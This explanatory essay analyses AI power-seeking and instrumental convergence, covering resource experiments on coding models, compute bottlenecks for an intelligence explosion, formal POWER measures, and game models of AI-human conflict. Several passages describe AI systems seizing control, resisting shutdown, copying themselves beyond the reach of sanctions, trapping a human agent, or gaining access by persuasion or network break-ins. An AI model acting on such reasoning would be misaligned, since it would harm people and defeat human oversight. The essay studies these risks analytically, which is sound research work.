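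The value of computation falls from 0.131 for the weakest model to almost nothing for the two strongest. The strong models already pass over 80% of the tests, and having so little room to improve could explain this, so Lyu and colleagues also looked at 24 programs that every model repaired badly without help. On these, information was worth between 0.12 and 0.25 to each model, but computation was still worth only about 0.03 to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with no effect. The same planning step thus adds different amounts for different agents, as the truck does for the two neighbours, but here the most capable agents gain the least.

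Of the 36 interactions that Lyu and colleagues tested, 21 were significantly negative and none was significantly positive, although they had predicted that computation would make information and feedback more useful. Resources can also look like substitutes because no program can pass more than 100% of the tests. The negative interactions were generally larger among programs that each model initially repaired badly, which suggests that this limit does not explain them. However, some programs selected for their low initial scores scored low by chance. This makes the measured interactions more negative, so their exact size is uncertain.

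The researchers also tested four of the models on 126 failed attempts to fix problems in real software projects. The information they first supplied, five passages of project code retrieved by keyword search, was worth between −0.002 and 0.009, which is effectively nothing. A specification written from the actual fix was worth between 0.048 and 0.103.

One part of that specification described where the code needed to change, and the other described what the change had to achieve. By itself, the first part was worth between −0.03 and 0.02, and the second was worth between 0.013 and 0.047. For all four models, the full specification was worth between 0.034 and 0.115 more than the two parts added together, although for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference could be due to chance. The two parts were therefore complements, even though information, computation and feedback were mostly substitutes for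 each other.

### How well the agents chose

Lyu and colleagues also let four of the models choose one resource or none before revising. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for feedback in 95–100% of cases. GPT-5.6 asked for information in 49% of cases on the short exercises but preferred feedback on the software projects.

On the short exercises, the three models that nearly always chose feedback got only 10–27% of the gain available from the best choice for each program. They would have done significantly better by choosing at random, and better still by always asking for information. GPT-5.6 gained 0.071 on average, against 0.050 for random choices, but the difference could be due to chance. On the software projects, always asking for information would have beaten all four models' own choices. Changing the order of the options did not remove the preference for feedback.

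But asking for information is not always the best choice. On the short exercises, the resource that was best on average was not the best one for 28% to 45% of programs, depending on the model. The specifications also came from correct solutions, which an agent working on an unsolved problem would not have. And each model could revise only once. Feedback might be worth more to an agent that can run its program repeatedly, because the agent can also use it to decide when to stop.

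Choosing resources one at a time worked well because they were mostly substitutes. Lyu and colleagues tested a rule that repeatedly adds the resource with the highest gain per token among those that still fit the token budget. On the short exercises, it achieved 80–99% of the gain from the best bundle within that budget. The same rule would fail completely for the neighbour who has no truck and can't drive, because it doesn't evaluate complements as a bundle. Neither a truck nor the ability to drive adds anything by itself, so she would never acquire either, even if both together were cheap.

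### The elasticity of substitution

So far we have assumed that an agent either has a resource or lacks it. Some resources come in quantities, such as computing power (compute) and hours of work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one such resource can replace another. If hourly wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that produces the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to hours of work by σ%.

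The usual formula assumes that σ is the same at every level of input. For compute K and labour L, output is:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, and output depends only on the scarcer one. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas form. As σ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes, and output is their weighted sum.

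The table gives the factor by which output grows when compute increases and labour stays fixed. Compute and labour start in equal amounts and have equal weights.

| Elasticity σ | Compute × 2 | Compute × 10 | Compute × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 500.5 |

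Doubling compute raises output by similar amounts for every σ from 0.5 upwards, but a thousandfold increase has very different effects depending on σ. At σ = 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double output, while at σ = 2, output can grow without limit. Small changes in the inputs therefore provide little evidence about the effects of very large ones.

Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output in this formula, so the interaction between doubling compute and doubling labour is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for strict complements, about 0.17 for Cobb–Douglas and 0 for perfect substitutes. It is still slightly positive at σ = 2. More labour therefore makes additional compute more useful even when the inputs are gross substitutes, unless they are perfect substitutes.

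### Compute and labour in AI research

σ affects how far AI systems could accelerate AI research. If these systems could do the intellectual work of human researchers, a company could add research labour by running more copies or more efficient ones, but it would still need compute to run experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse whether better algorithms alone could produce explosive progress on a fixed amount of hardware. They conclude that if σ is above 1, such an explosion is possible as long as research has high enough returns. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits the research. An explosion would then require each improvement in algorithms to make further improvements so much easier to find that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

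Both possibilities have some intuitive appeal. Researchers with more time to think can design better experiments and learn more from small ones, so labour can partly replace compute. But they may eventually have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour gross substitutes.

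Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Compute has become cheaper, but these models have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

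The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction has no effect on either estimate, but a fraction that changed over time could bias both. Such a change would be a particular problem for the version with large experiments, where a constant fraction implies that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

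Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across several checks. However, when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the boundary at 1 that matters for their argument.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence about compute as mixed. According to the paper, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

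Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI systems can do. He treats the tasks as gross complements, with σ = 0.61 as a central value and a range from 0 to 0.83. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks that only people can do then limit total research. If L is the amount of human research labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, this limit is:

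Maximum research = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output to at most about 6 times what people alone achieve. If it can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. So the same additional AI labour can add very little or a great deal, depending on how many tasks the AI can do.

In Tadepalli's model, sustained acceleration requires AI systems both to take over new tasks quickly enough and to become efficient enough at the tasks they already do. Neither kind of progress can replace the other. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 45% for the rate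 of efficiency progress. However, he models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so he does not answer the question that Whitfill and Wu raised.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the two earlier estimates inconclusive and propose better ways to measure how compute and labour combine. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, although this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Along with current progress, the answers would provide all four terms of the interaction formula.

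Cunningham and colleagues also show how a bottleneck can stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, the total would fall only by half. Early improvements would speed up progress, but later ones would have less and less effect.

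Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or hardware. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. Spread evenly over those points, the productivity gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that total research effort tends to rise less than engineers' productivity because research also needs compute. They conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining over this period, but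 that the effect per point appears to be growing.

### More code than software

In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Releasing software also requires someone to decide what to build, test it and fix what fails, and these steps may not have sped up as much as the coding.

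The two figures cannot determine how strongly coding and the other work complement each other. If they have equal weights, a 180% rise in coding produces a 30% rise in releases when σ is about 0.3, which makes them strong gross complements. Cobb–Douglas, with σ = 1, gives almost the same result if coding has a weight of only one quarter. But if coding rose tenfold and the other work stayed the same, releases would be about 34% above their original level with σ = 0.3 and about 78% above it with Cobb–Douglas. Some of the additional code may also be less useful than the code people wrote before, in which case the increase in coding overstates how much the input grew.

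## Prospective power: resources held for later use and the responses of others

The calculations so far compare an agent that has a resource with one that lacks it, at a single moment. But an agent that acquires a resource today may learn to use it next year, lose it before then, or alarm its neighbours. Prospective power is the power an agent can expect to have at a later time, given what may happen in between.

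### Power an agent already has

Rob Miles's puzzle about the boxed AI system applies to the truck too. Suppose the neighbour who can drive finds a truck that she can take only today. An optimal policy takes it, so if exactly one of the four places is valuable, her POWER is already 1 before she takes the truck, ignoring the short delay. It is still 1 afterwards, so taking the truck seems to add nothing.

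TurnTrout replied to Miles that an agent with consistent beliefs about the future doesn't expect to gain power. He compared this to conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Power changes when something surprises the agent, especially if the agent is not acting optimally. For example, an AI system that believes getting out of its box is too hard will see itself as much more powerful only after somebody lets it out.

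Suppose the driver has a 20% chance of winning a truck in a raffle. Her power before the draw is 0.25 + 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.40. It rises by 0.60 if she wins and falls by 0.15 if she loses. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average out to zero. The truck still adds 0.75 to her power, which is the difference between her power if she wins and her power if she loses.

The same comparison resolves Miles's case, consistent with the rule from Turner and colleagues that power-seeking depends on where each available action leads. The driver's power is 1 if she takes the truck and 0.25 if she permanently gives it up. Taking the truck doesn't change her power, but declining it would reduce it by 0.75.

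The difference is this large only if she can't get another truck after declining this one. If she has an 80% chance of finding another just as soon, her power after declining is 0.85, and the first truck adds only 0.15.

### A truck for someone who cannot drive yet

Suppose the neighbour who cannot drive is taking lessons and has a 0.4 chance of learning in time to use the truck. The truck has no operability for her today, but it raises her expected power from 0.25 to 0.55, a gain of 0.30. If paying for parking and insurance reduces her power by 0.1, the net gain is 0.20. Holding the truck raises her expected power overall if 0.75 times her chance of learning in time exceeds 0.1, so the chance must be above about 0.13.

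This assumes that she can never get another truck. If she could easily find one after passing her test, she would have no reason to pay for parking now. With a 50% chance of finding one later, holding the truck now adds 0.15 before costs, and with an 80% chance it adds only 0.06. At a holding cost of 0.1, keeping the truck is worthwhile only if her chance of finding another one is below two thirds.

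Whether she can stop paying also matters. Suppose half of all learners discover midway that they will never be able to drive, and they can then give the truck away and avoid the second half of the cost. The expected cost falls from 0.1 to 0.075, so holding the truck now is worthwhile at any chance of learning above 0.10. The saving illustrates option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

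A resource can lose its usefulness while its owner is still learning to use it. Suppose someone needs six months to learn to use a truck, and each month the truck has a 10% chance of breaking down beyond repair. Even if the truck survives, the delay makes it worth less to the learner if they discount later results, say by 5% a month.

| Conditions over six months | Expected gain at a 0.4 chance of learning | Chance of learning needed to cover a cost of 0.1 |
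|---|---|---|
| The truck lasts and delay doesn't matter | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Delay only | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Breakdowns only | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Someone unsure which skill she will acquire has a reason to hold money instead of a resource that requires a particular skill. Suppose she has a 0.4 chance of learning to drive, a 0.4 chance of learning to sail and a 0.2 chance of learning neither, and a boat would reach the same three places as a truck. A truck alone or a boat alone adds 0.30 to her prospective power. Enough money to buy either one adds 0.60, provided both are still for sale when she needs one.

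### Which to acquire first

The truck and the skill to drive it are complements, so someone who lacks both must decide which to get first. Suppose buying the truck uses up 0.2 units of power, taking lessons uses up 0.05, and lessons succeed 40% of the time. If she buys the truck first, her average net gain is 0.4 · 0.75 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05. If she takes lessons first, it is 0.4 · (0.75 − 0.2) − 0.05 = 0.17, because she buys the truck only if she passes.

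She should therefore take the lessons first if a truck will probably still be for sale afterwards, and buy the truck now if the chance of that is below about 45%. If she can resell the truck for what she paid, the order doesn't matter, because failing the lessons would lose her only what she spent on them.

Sometimes an agent needs the resource to learn the skill. If lessons succeed only 10% of the time without a truck to practise in, taking them first yields 0.005, and buying the truck first is again better, at 0.05.

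An AI agent faces the same choice about processors that its software cannot use yet. If it can rent them later at a similar price, it gains little by acquiring them now, and newer chips may make them obsolete before the software is ready. If processors are scarce and others are buying them, acquiring them early can be worthwhile even if the agent has only a modest chance of ever using them. So an agent that expects its capabilities to grow has more reason to acquire resources than its present capabilities alone would give it.

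### When other agents respond

Carlsmith's observation that people seek power when they can get, use and keep it cheaply leaves room for others to make keeping it expensive. Suppose that if the learner takes the truck, there is a probability q that people in the town respond by stripping her of all power, so that she cannot reach even the near place. She pays the holding cost either way. Taking the truck pays if

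(1 − q) · 0.55 − 0.1 > 0.25

which holds while q is below about 0.36. The limit depends on what the agent stands to gain and what it already has:

| Agent, with a holding cost of 0.1 | Power without the truck | Power with it if nobody responds | Highest q at which taking it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can drive, otherwise on foot | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Has a 0.4 chance of learning to drive | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
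| Can drive and already reaches three places | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Will never drive | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never pays |

At q = 0.5, the learner's expected power falls from 0.25 to 0.175 if she takes the truck. Being able to leave the truck parked no longer rules out a loss, because people react to her having it.

A threat also deters an agent from taking a resource only to the extent that declining it is safer. Suppose the town has a 0.3 probability of stripping the learner of her power even if she declines the truck. Her expected power without the truck is then 0.175, and taking it gives her more expected power at any q below 0.5.

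*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar calculation to contrast nuclear deterrence with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking first is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

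V* = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 10, success must be worth more than 12 if π is 0.5, and more than 100 if π is 0.1. The paper argues that an AGI race has no such safeguard, because a country that builds a controllable AGI first would dominate the others too completely for them to retaliate. If it builds one it cannot control, the countries that held back are ruined too.

Other agents may respond to power that nobody has yet. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, which is a lead large enough to let it impose its will. A rival state must decide whether to start a conflict before that happens, without knowing whether the leading state would use its advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leading state therefore has a reason to signal restraint while the rival can still act. In the truck example, people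 who fear what the learner might do with a truck have a reason to act before she passes her test.

Fear of such a response can make aggression more attractive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system that can stay peaceful or try to seize control, and human authorities that can trust it or try to shut it down first. If confrontation is worth less to the system than peace, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. But confrontation becomes more attractive relative to peace if the system expects to be shut down, so there is a second equilibrium in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

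These calculations assume that the agent cares about threats and that others can carry them out. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions both assumptions for a highly capable AI system outside human control. If the system can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even physical force may not work against it. The doubt about whether threats would work seems stronger than the doubt about whether the system would care. A system that seeks power because power is useful for its goals has the same reason to avoid losing it. But if its copies can survive any attack, q is close to zero.

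### Keeping a resource from a rival

Suppose a neighbour who will never learn to drive knows that if she leaves the truck, a rival will take it. There is a 50% chance that he would park it across her footpath, which would leave her with no power. Leaving the truck therefore gives her an expected power of 0.125. Taking it and never using it gives her 0.15, even after subtracting 0.1 for the burden of holding it. Taking the truck gives her more expected power than leaving it if the chance that the rival would block the path is above 40%.

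The truck's marginal power gain for her is still zero, because it compares having the truck with the truck being absent from her life. But if she didn't have it, her rival would. Disabling the truck would serve her just as well, and selling it to someone harmless would serve her better. An idle resource is therefore weak evidence that its owner was wrong to acquire it.

### POWER with several agents

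Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent, with everyone else as part of the environment. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Turner then supervised Jacob Stavrianos's project on this question. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which presents that work, treats a player's power as what the player could get while everyone else keeps to a given strategy.

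In this model, each player privately learns a goal, called a type t, and all players then act at the same time. Let σ be the list of everyone's strategies. Player i's POWER is

POWERᵢ(σ) = E_t [ maxₐ E(reward to i | t, a, the others' strategies in σ) ]

The outer average is over the goals that player i might have, and the player picks the best action a for each goal. Turner first considered assuming that everyone else works against whatever goal the player has, but decided this was not quite right. A player's situation includes what the others are actually doing, just as a single agent's situation includes its state.

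Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' POWER is at least that total. The two are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

For example, suppose one neighbour hides the key to the only truck in one of two sheds, and her rival may search one shed. Whoever ends up with the key gets 1 and the other gets 0. If she always hides it on the left and he always searches on the right, she keeps the truck and her POWER is 1. But his POWER is also 1, because he could win every time by searching on the left. Their POWER sums to 2, although only one of them can have the truck. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2, and the sum is 1.

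When a player improves, their own POWER stays the same, because the formula already assumes the best reply, but other players' POWER falls. If the neighbour starts hiding the key at random while her rival still searches on the right, her POWER stays at 1 and his falls to 1/2. Stavrianos uses the term power-scarcity for the general idea that, as agents get better at taking their opportunities, one agent's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense.

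One commenter found this rather obvious, since the better one player plays a constant-sum game, the less the others can win. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected the sum to be constant for any strategies, when it is constant only if everyone plays well.

The theorem covers only players whose interests are directly opposed. Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much POWER as in the best case. The follow-up *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* treats the two cases as the ends of a scale from conflict to agreement. Tarsney similarly holds that power is plausibly partly rivalrous when agents want different things, but not inherently so.

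Because the players act simultaneously, nobody can see a rival take the truck and then retaliate. Turner mentions another kind of power that the formula omits. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who convinces her opponent that she will tear off her own steering wheel can force him to give way. Being able to steer is a disadvantage here because it makes her threat to drive straight less credible.

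### A human and an AI system in a maze

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) measures POWER for two simulated agents that act repeatedly. Agent H represents a human, and agent A represents a powerful AI system that learns much faster. Harris and Suo gave H many randomly chosen goals and computed its best policy for each one while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and computed A's best policy against each of them. They calculated each agent's POWER with the usual formula, except that for H they used the value its frozen policy obtains after A adapts to it, instead of the highest value H could obtain.

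The two agents moved around a maze of 31 cells. Their goals were statistically independent, so they had no built-in reason to help or oppose each other. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across all the positions they could occupy. A correlation of −1 would mean that positions giving one agent more POWER always gave the other correspondingly less.

| How far ahead the agents look | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
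|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. For instance, when short-sighted agents could share a cell, H's POWER in one position was 0.680 if A was in a corridor, but 0.653 if A was at a junction, where A could move in more directions.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell gave short-sighted agents a common interest in keeping apart, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way. The same rule sharpened the conflict between far-sighted agents, because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest exactly where it could do this, and the advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. A gained by restricting H, much as the neighbour gains by keeping a truck from her rival.

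The agents' goals had to agree only some of the time to remove the conflict. In a smaller grid of nine cells, Harris and Suo gave the agents identical goals some of the time and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until their goals were identical about 20% of the time. When their goals were always identical, the agents had identical POWER in every state.

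The negative correlations depend partly on how Harris and Suo defined goals. They assigned a separate random reward to each *pair* of positions, so A's movements change H's reward even if the agents never touch. If each agent cared only about its own position, conflict would arise only from physical interference, such as blocking the corridor. If the agents could also share cells, A's position would not affect H's POWER, and the correlation would be zero.

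H also never adapts to A, so it cannot retaliate, bargain or learn to stay out of the corridor. Harris and Suo defend the frozen policies as representing an AI system that learns far faster than people, and describe their results as examples, not a systematic study. Turner has since added a more general caution to the online version of Stavrianos's essay, saying he now considers it a mistake to treat reward functions as an AI system's goals, because rewards shape a system during training and need not be what it ends up pursuing.

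### Losing power to an agent that means to help

An agent can lose power even when no rival is trying to take it. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one person's empowerment in grid worlds with more than one person. The assistants could significantly reduce another person's influence over the environment. For example, a household robot that clears boxes from a corridor for one resident might put them in front of another resident's door.

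Measuring such losses requires a baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the difference between what a person could have attained at the start and what she actually attains. She receives advice from an AI system and her preferences are known, so the measure needs no distribution over goals. By this measure, advice can disempower her by leading her to give up good options, even if she follows it willingly.

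Measuring prospective power also requires an assumption about what others will do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) distinguishes a person's cautious estimate of her prospects, which allows for the worst the AI system might do, from the system's own estimate, which uses what it will actually do. The paper bases its measure of human power on the system's estimate. If the learner doesn't know that a reliable robot will drive her anywhere she asks, she has more power by this measure than she realises, but she may plan as though she had to walk.

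*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with the kind of measure that Heitzig and Potham use. In simulated random environments with several agents, the measures were correlated but far from interchangeable, so the choice between them matters here too.

### Paying for the power to seize resources

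An AI system that wants resources held by others must first be able to take them. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) asks whether a system whose only goal is to make paperclips would acquire that ability. He uses "power" more narrowly, to mean the strength to take things from others. In his model, based on the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, any agent can seize everything a weaker agent holds. The act of seizing itself uses up no resources, and weaker agents cannot join forces.

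If the AI system is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it takes everything. Gans points out that always being able to make more paperclips requires suitable technology, since much of the world is useless to an ordinary paperclip factory. The system gains by spending resources on better technology as long as each unit it spends makes more than one further unit usable.

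Strength has a price as well. Gans assumes that a new system has no resources and no strength. Let people be ranked by strength from 0 to 1, let f(s) be the resources held by the person of strength s, and let c(y) be the cost of reaching strength y. The system chooses y to maximise what it has left:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose everyone holds the same amount and the total is 1. If c(y) = 0.4y², the system always gains by getting stronger, so it seizes everything, spends 0.4 on its strength and keeps 0.6. If c(y) = y², it stops at y = 0.5, because subduing anyone stronger would use more resources than they own. It takes half of the resources, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25.

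The system must also be able to pay for each step out of what it has already taken. Suppose stronger people own more, with f(s) = 2s, and c(y) = 0.5y. Taking everything would leave a profit of 0.5. But the weakest people own so little that the system would run a loss until y = 0.5, and it can't get that far if it starts with nothing. A loan or income from trade could cover the early losses.

Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by building specialised AI systems, and that gaining strength requires one that specialises in accumulating power. This changes the outcome because the paperclip system would then face the problem that humans face with AI, which is that its creation would be stronger than it, have a different goal and keep whatever it seized. The paperclip system would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches such a system on. It would still build research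 systems, because they lack the strength to take its resources. On Gans's assumptions, the gain from acquiring a more powerful helper is negative, even though the helper could seize far more than its creator could.

Gans considers two objections. The first is that the paperclip system might be better than humans at giving its creation the right goal, such as handing over what it seizes. He replies that the creation could never be certain it had finished its job, so it might go on accumulating power and refuse to switch itself off. The second is that a system might improve itself directly, without creating a separate agent, and still keep its original goal. Gans says he cannot settle in his paper whether that is possible, and grants that the danger returns if it is.

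The argument therefore offers little reassurance about a system that can strengthen itself in small steps, for instance by getting more processors, or one that can reliably check its helper's goals. It applies best to a system that needs a stronger successor and doubts it can control one.

Gans concludes that self-regulating AI systems would get resources only through voluntary trade and could not make humans worse off. But voluntary trade protects only the people who agree to it. If a paperclip system earned enough money to buy most of the world's steel, a builder who had never dealt with it would have to pay more for steel or go without.

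## The instrumental convergence argument, premise by premise

An AI system with a use for steel might buy up much of the world's supply, take it by force, or buy one tonne and stop. Knowing that steel is useful does not settle which. The instrumental convergence argument goes from the usefulness of resources to danger for people in several steps. Separated, they are five premises about an agent and a resource:

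1. The agent can use the resource, now or later, directly or by trade.
2. That use helps with most of the final goals the agent might have.
3. The gain exceeds what the agent gives up and risks to get the resource.
4. An agent in this position will try to get the resource.
5. It will go on acquiring resources until it endangers people.

If all five premises are true of most capable AI agents, such agents are dangerous by default. But any premise can be false while the ones before it are true. For example, a driver could use a second truck but may have no reason to pay for it. The list leaves out whether people will build such agents and how hard it is to give them safe goals. Those are separate premises in Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad analyses.

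### Power as holdings and power as ability

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without any downside, then more of it is useful to every agent by definition.

This charge leads to a dilemma about resources. If "power" means ability that the agent can actually use, it is useful almost by definition, but, as with Carlsmith's definition, nothing follows about any particular resource. If "power" means holdings, such as trucks, processors or money, the claim that it is useful is no longer trivial, but it is often false. A truck adds nothing for the neighbour who cannot drive it, sell it or learn to drive in time. This problem can be hard to notice when an argument switches from one meaning to the other. Such an argument starts from the truism that power helps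 with any goal and concludes that an AI system will collect processors, without establishing that this system could use them.

Tarsney quotes Gallow's charge and concedes that his own results about larger sets of lotteries are elementary, but he denies that they are tautologies in any damaging sense. Gallow's definition concerns the ends an agent happens to have, while Tarsney's concerns the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, whatever its ends, so claims about what agents with unknown ends will choose still need proof. The results also imply that an agent may give something up or take risks to get a larger range of outcomes, which goes beyond merely preferring to have one.

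This answers the charge that the results are empty, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma for resources. Tarsney's results apply only once we know that a resource enlarges the range of outcomes open to the agent. We can't settle that with a definition of power, because it is a factual question about the agent.

The best defence of the first premise is that a very capable AI system would be like the driver with respect to almost everything, as Bostrom's condition about mature technology suggests. Suppose that using a resource takes all five components of operability (physical access, permission, knowledge, an interface and time), and that an agent has each one for half of all resources, independently of the others. It can then use only about 3% of resources. If it has each component for 90% of resources, it can use 59%, and at 99% it can use 95%. An agent that keeps improving on all five components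 therefore eventually becomes able to use nearly everything.

But intelligence need not improve every component. Suppose the agent acquires all the knowledge, interfaces and time it needs, while physical access and permission each stay at 50%. It can now use 25% of resources, or 50% if it ignores the rules and nobody enforces them. Similarly, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) note in *Robustness and Resource Control* that, apart from its intelligence, an AI system might start with internet access but no body or money, and might then want people around to trade with.

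A sufficiently capable system could use its intelligence to get access to resources, for instance by persuading an employee or breaking into a network. That would make the first premise true of many more resources, but the drawbacks and risks of acquiring them would then include those of the persuasion or break-in. Being able to use a resource also doesn't guarantee a large gain from it. In the coding experiments by Lyu and colleagues, extra planning helped the strongest models least.

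### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The second premise says that the use serves most final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to support Omohundro's original claim that it does. Their universe consists of n separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The actions available in region i depend on the resources Rᵢ that the agent has put there, and form a set Aᵢ(Rᵢ). An action changes the state of its region, and it may consume resources, return them or produce more. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

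U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest.

The sets Aᵢ(Rᵢ) contain all the model's assumptions about how agents turn resources into action. The modeller decides which resources make which actions possible, and can treat technology as another resource. In the truck example, only someone with both a truck and a second resource representing the skill of driving could drive to a far place. An agent can also leave a resource unallocated, so having more never hurts it.

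Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to a region if the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. They use "cheap lunch" for a way of acting in a region that gives back the resources it uses and yields additional ones, such as building solar panels.

Let u be the most utility that the agent could get outside a region without any resources from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region would supply what the agent needs for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u. If the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal strategy then extracts resources from it. A further theorem extends this result to an agent that does care about the region, as long as the strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δu, where Δu is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

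Suppose a driver values reaching a distant place at 1 and a nearby place at 0.25, and the only truck is in a region whose state doesn't matter to her. Every optimal strategy takes the truck. If she does care about the region, she still takes the truck unless the region's state makes a difference of at least 0.75 to her. If she can't drive, no strategy that uses the truck is worth more than 0.25, so the theorem doesn't imply that she takes it. The theorem therefore requires that the agent be able to use the resource, but it doesn't establish how many goals meet this condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that most agents would have a strong incentive to gather resources, assuming that resources make many other actions possible in the real world.

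Their worked example, the Bit Universe, makes that assumption as strong as it could be. Each region contains m bits. At each step and in each region, the agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and weights some regions more than others. If it gives one region no weight and there are at least m zeros elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns the zeros there or flips them to ones, except perhaps one.

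Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this region to the one where people live, and conclude that a powerful agent would not leave people alone by default. It would trade with them only as long as trade yielded more than taking what they have. But the agent would take resources from every region of the Bit Universe because energy from any region can flip a bit in any other, which makes every resource fully usable for every goal the agent could have. The example therefore illustrates what follows from the first two premises but gives no independent reason to believe them.

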